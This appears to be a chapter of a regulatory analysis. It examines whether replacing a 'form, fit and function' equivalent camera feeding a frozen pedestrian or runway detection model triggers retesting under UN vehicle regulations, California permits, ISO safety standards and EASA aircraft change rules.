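A carmaker or aircraft manufacturer usually answers for both the camera and the model that reads its images. This mostly avoids the problem seen in breast screening, where one company can update the machine without warning the company that supplies the AI. The main question is whether the manufacturer, or the authority that approves its product, treats a new camera as a change that needs testing.

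This section considers one case under each set of rules. A supplier stops making the windscreen camera that feeds a car's pedestrian detector. It offers a successor with the same housing, connector, resolution, frame rate and field of view, and sells it as a "form, fit and function" equivalent. The successor contains a newer image sensor and ISP. The carmaker fits the new camera and leaves the detector unchanged.

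### Whether "equivalent" covers the pixels

Engineers use the phrase "form, fit and function" to decide whether one part can replace another without a redesign. Form is the part's shape, size and mass, fit is how it mounts and connects to the parts around it, and function is what it does. Form and fit don't cover the image a camera produces, so whether a change in the image rules out a replacement camera depends on how the specification describes the camera's function.

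Suppose a camera specification requires 30 colour frames a second at a given resolution, with an SNR of at least 5 in dim light. Both of the hypothetical sensors compared earlier would pass if the new camera's lens kept the same field of view, even though their average pixel values differ by 22%. Two ISPs with different tone curves would also both deliver "8-bit colour video".

A longer specification could include the sensor's gain and noise, its colour response, the tone curve and the amount of sharpening. That would catch many bad replacements, but someone would have to choose a tolerance for each property. A 2% error in the focal length reduced one 3D detector's average precision by almost a third, and a purchasing department could easily accept 2% as normal variation between lenses. Nor can anyone set a tolerance for a property that hasn't been identified. Years after the Scottish mammography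 update, nobody knows which change in the image tripled Mia's recall rate.

The notion covers pixel statistics only if someone writes them into the camera's function, and even then incompletely. It would be better to define the function as letting the frozen detector still find the pedestrians, which a non-inferiority test on paired recordings can check. The result would apply only to that detector, because the Toyota rigs showed that a camera can be a tolerable replacement for one model and useless for another.

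### Type approval under United Nations rules

The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries approve vehicles before sale under UN regulations, each of which covers one subject, such as braking or lane keeping. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, a test organisation that works for a national approval authority. If the vehicle passes, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer can build any number of copies. Other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval.

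Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, as reproduced by Glama, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to a vehicle type that affects the type's technical performance or the documentation the regulation requires. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report. If it extends the approval to the modified vehicle, it numbers the extension and informs the other countries.

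When a carmaker replaces a camera, the relevant approvals are those for functions that use it, such as emergency braking. If the approval documents name the old camera, the carmaker would probably have to notify the authority. If they describe only "a forward-facing camera", the carmaker has to judge whether the new one affects performance. A supplier's claim that the two cameras are equivalent suggests that it doesn't.

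Repeating the approval tests would catch a serious failure. But UN tests for pedestrian braking use a dummy in daylight, and the two sensors differ most in the dark. A few successful runs also can't show whether a detector finds 90% of pedestrians or 88%.

Spare parts are harder to control. An extension covers cars built from then on, but a car built with the old camera may receive the new one years later as a replacement, and the approval tests never covered that combination.

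### Software updates under Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software changes, including those made after sale. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (*UN Regulation No 156*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The EU later added it to the requirements for approving whole vehicles because an update may affect other approved systems in the vehicle, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex.

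The regulation requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system, meaning a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. According to RDW's *Software updates*, a guide from the Dutch approval authority, the system covers the period after production as well as development. For each update, the manufacturer has to:

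1. Identify the software versions and relevant hardware of the approved systems, before and after the update.
2. Identify the other systems that interact with the updated one.
3. Check that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target vehicle.
4. Assess whether the update affects any approved system, including whether old test results still cover the vehicle.
5. Record the purpose and effects of the update, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

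The question in the fourth step is nearly the right one for a camera. If new firmware brightens the shadows, the pedestrian detector's test results may no longer apply to the vehicle, even though the detector's software hasn't changed. A carmaker that carries out the second step carefully would notice that the detector depends on the camera.

The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version or changes its configuration parameters. Replacing a camera therefore involves a software update if the new one needs a new driver or new calibration values, but may not if it comes with its firmware installed and imitates the old camera's data format. The more closely the new camera imitates the old one, the less likely the replacement is to trigger the procedure for software updates.

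Even when an update goes through the procedure, the vehicle's software identification number may not change. Manufacturers can give the software behind each approval a Regulation X Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of the UN regulation. For example, R157SWIN identifies the software approved for automated lane keeping under Regulation 157. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, but the manufacturer has to change it only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval. If the manufacturer decides that new camera firmware doesn't affect the approval, the number can stay the same. A monitor that checks version records should therefore read the camera's firmware version.

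The compatibility check has a similar weakness because it relies on the last known configuration. A garage might fit the new camera without telling the carmaker. If the carmaker later retrains the detector for each camera, it would send the car the version for the old one, even though it had followed every step of the procedure.

The regulation allows an over-the-air update that requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, to proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control. Calibration corrects where the camera points and how its lens projects the scene, but not the brightness or noise of its pixels.

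Officials are still revising the system. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would require manufacturers to give technical services information on the hardware and software that influence performance. It would apply to the regulations on emergency braking and lane keeping, among others. The proposal would also let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software of new and already registered cars, for example when hardware changes during production, and avoid duplicate tests where possible. With separate approvals, cars with the old camera could keep the old detector while new cars get a retrained one.

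Which approvals need an identification number is also under discussion. One interpretation, from a document on the regulation's revised edition summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, is that manufacturers need a number for every approval they assess when updating registered vehicles, except for systems they do not plan to update.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, numbered 185 in the final draft, is for countries that use type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with other approval systems can adopt into their own law.

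According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-road tests, and monitoring after release.

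These summaries don't mention a separate rule for replacing a sensor, so the safety case would have to cover the change. If the evidence for pedestrian detection comes from drives with the old camera, the manufacturer needs a reason to believe that it still holds for the new one. This could work better than a fixed track test, which the new camera might pass even if detection fails at dusk. But the manufacturer has to see the camera as a relevant change, and an auditor has to know enough to question a claim that the two cameras are equivalent. Monitoring in service is even slower to reveal problems, because a missed pedestrian usually leaves no record unless the car brakes hard or hits someone.

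### Self-certification and California's permits

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. When a carmaker changes a camera, it decides for itself whether the car still complies. The federal standards don't set a general requirement for how well a driving model must detect objects, so a car with a weaker detector could meet them all and still have a safety defect that leads to a recall after the cars are on the road.

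States can add their own rules for driverless cars. In California, companies need a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they can carry paying passengers or sell such cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists seven changes for which a company must apply to amend the permit and wait for approval:

- a different or additional level of automation
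- new types of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- new geographic areas
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog
- an additional vehicle make or model
- different days or hours of operation

The list of changes that require an amended deployment permit doesn't include sensors. A company that only replaces the cameras on an approved model therefore doesn't need an amended permit. It would need one to put the same cameras on a new model, but only because the model is new.

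For most vehicles, an amendment requires a $3,275 fee, 25,000 miles of autonomous test driving on public roads and an updated safety case covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The required mileage is too short to estimate the crash rate well. A car that drives 25,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate as high as one per 8,300 miles at 95% confidence, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. But 25,000 miles of city driving would probably include thousands of encounters with pedestrians, and a car carrying both the old and new cameras could use those encounters for a paired comparison.

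The permit has no expiry date, so the safety case the DMV holds can describe cameras the fleet no longer uses. One provision that might close this gap lets the DMV suspend a permit if the company fails to report, within ten business days, a change to "the information or certifications" in its application. But apart from the seven changes above, the section it cites requires such notice only for names and contact details. A cautious company would report new cameras anyway.

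The rules also require companies to certify that they have tested the vehicles and are satisfied that they are safe for public roads. After a camera change, the company would have to decide whether that certification still holds. The DMV has since adopted the new rules, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. The DMV could do so if a camera change caused safety problems, though it might not know that the cameras had changed.

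California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) describes separate applications for original, renewed and modified testing permits.

### What the ISO standards ask

California's safety case must follow "relevant standards and best practices". For road vehicles, the main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO sells the full texts and makes only short summaries public, so most of what is publicly known about the detailed clauses comes from secondary accounts.

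**ISO 26262** covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Under its change management process, an engineer files a change request for the new camera and analyses which safety requirements, designs and tests it affects. An authorised person then accepts or rejects the change, and the team repeats the affected tests. For a camera, the analysis naturally covers failure rates, power supply, memory errors and whether the camera reports its own faults. The new camera may do well on all of these and still produce images with darker shadows. That isn't a malfunction if the camera meets its specification, so the process can finish without anyone running the detector on the new images.

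The standard also allows a "proven in use" argument, in which a part's service record replaces some of the usual safety evidence. The requirement depends on the part's safety integrity level, from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. For level D, the record has to show a rate of relevant incidents below one per billion hours, at 70% confidence. If a part has run for t hours without an incident, the highest rate compatible with that record is

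rate = −ln(1 − 0.7) / t = 1.2 / t

so t has to be at least 1.2 billion hours. At an hour's driving a day, that would take 3.3 million cars a full year. Level B allows ten times the rate and needs a tenth of the hours.

The old camera may have such a record, but the new one has none. The detector cannot simply keep its own record either, because that record comes from the old camera's images and the argument holds only for comparable conditions of use. The record is also weak evidence about detection, since it counts only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and so leaves out cases such as a detector overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement.

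ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, which ISO 26262 leaves out. This area is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The usual example is a sensor or algorithm reaching its performance limits. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a limit, and classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They then test until the remaining risk is acceptable.

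A new camera can move scenarios between the groups in ISO 21448. If the new sensor saturates on a sunlit white van, a scenario that was known and harmless becomes possibly hazardous, and the team has to evaluate it again. Under the standard, the carmaker should therefore check how the images change, or at least how the detector responds to them. The standard doesn't list image properties or set a margin, so the depth of the investigation depends on the team.

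**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors in an AI component's output, faults in its hardware or development, and the data used for training and testing. It also calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough across the inputs it will receive.

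If images from the new camera differ from those in the test set, the old evidence no longer covers the frozen model's inputs, even though its weights haven't changed. A carmaker that applies ISO/PAS 8800 carefully would have to show that the difference doesn't matter or collect new data. But an engineer who takes a claim of "form, fit and function equivalent" at face value may record no change to the inputs. None of the three standards is law, though a court or regulator may ask why a company ignored them.

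ISO 24089, a standard for updates, is the closest match to Regulation 156, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency.

### Major and minor changes to an aircraft

A small aircraft might use a similar camera to feed a network that finds the runway. The supplier might then discontinue that camera and offer the same kind of equivalent.

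An aircraft design has a type certificate, and the manufacturer needs approval for every change to it. *21.A.90A Scope*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), classifies changes as minor or major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on a list of characteristics. In the British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, the list includes mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics and anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major.

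The classification determines who examines the change (UK CAA, *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)*). EASA approves major changes, while a design organisation with the right privileges can approve its own minor ones. The manufacturer therefore has to decide whether the new camera has an appreciable effect, possibly before EASA hears about it.

Replacing a camera with one of the same mass, mounting, power consumption and reliability looks like a minor change on every item of the list except "operational characteristics", which are affected if the network now finds the runway later or loses it in haze. Engineers have some reason to check for such effects, because the UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* advises people who classify changes to always consider how disciplines interact, including one system with another. Bentley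 (2022), in a training company's review of EASA's guidance, adds that a change is major if it requires an adjustment to the type-certification basis, the set of requirements that the design had to meet.

The severity of a failure also matters. A weaker detector may be a nuisance if the network only highlights the runway for a pilot who can already see it, but a confident mistake could be catastrophic if the network guides an automatic landing. The guidance treats changes that affect such functions as major. Changes to safety-critical software are also usually major, but the network's software hasn't changed, so checking it for modified code would find nothing.

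Aviation controls spare parts more tightly than the car industry does. A mechanic can fit a camera with a different part number only if the aircraft's approved data allows it, so somebody in the design organisation must have assessed the replacement. However, if that assessment defines the camera's function only as "supplies video to the landing system", a camera whose images differ from the original's would pass.

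### Learning assurance

Certifying conventional aircraft software involves tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A neural network has no line of code for "recognise a runway in haze", so this method can't show that the network does what it should. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a set of steps to establish that training and testing justify confidence in a model. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning isn't binding law, but it sets out what EASA expects from applicants and shows how it approaches projects. Three of the paper's themes are relevant to the camera.

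The first is the operating domain, the conditions under which the network will work. The applicant has to define it for the network's inputs as well as the aircraft's flight. For a camera-based system, the definition should include the properties of the images, which depend on the sensor, in addition to altitude and visibility. The concept paper also expects the system to check during operation that its inputs stay within the domain.

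The training and test sets have to represent the operating domain, including its rare parts. Suppose the new camera's shadows are less noisy than any in the training data. Engineers can see that the test set no longer represents part of the domain if the domain's definition includes noise level. With a definition that includes only resolution and field of view, the old data still appears representative.

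The third is configuration management. The applicant has to identify and version the model, the datasets and the other items used to produce the model, and keep them under change control. These records would let an engineer find out which camera and firmware supplied the training images, which is necessary for telling whether the new camera lies outside the old domain or resembles part of it.

Together, these requirements make a camera replacement visible in a way that "form, fit and function" doesn't, but the applicant would still have to decide which image properties belong in the domain. Testing the network on flights with both cameras, including approaches in haze and low sun, would provide more direct evidence.

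### The joint aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for aircraft, are preparing a shared standard to guide the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. According to committee slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the joint committee began work in 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024.

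The draft went out for public comment on 1 August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The slides give a publication target of June 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. A EUROCAE work programme lists June 2027 for both supporting information for the standard and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning (EUROCAE).

Even after the standard is published, EASA and its counterparts would have to accept it as a way of showing compliance, and manufacturers would then need experience of applying it to changes as well as to new systems. In the meantime, a manufacturer whose runway camera goes out of production has to agree with EASA, for its own aircraft, on what evidence would show that the frozen network still works with a replacement.
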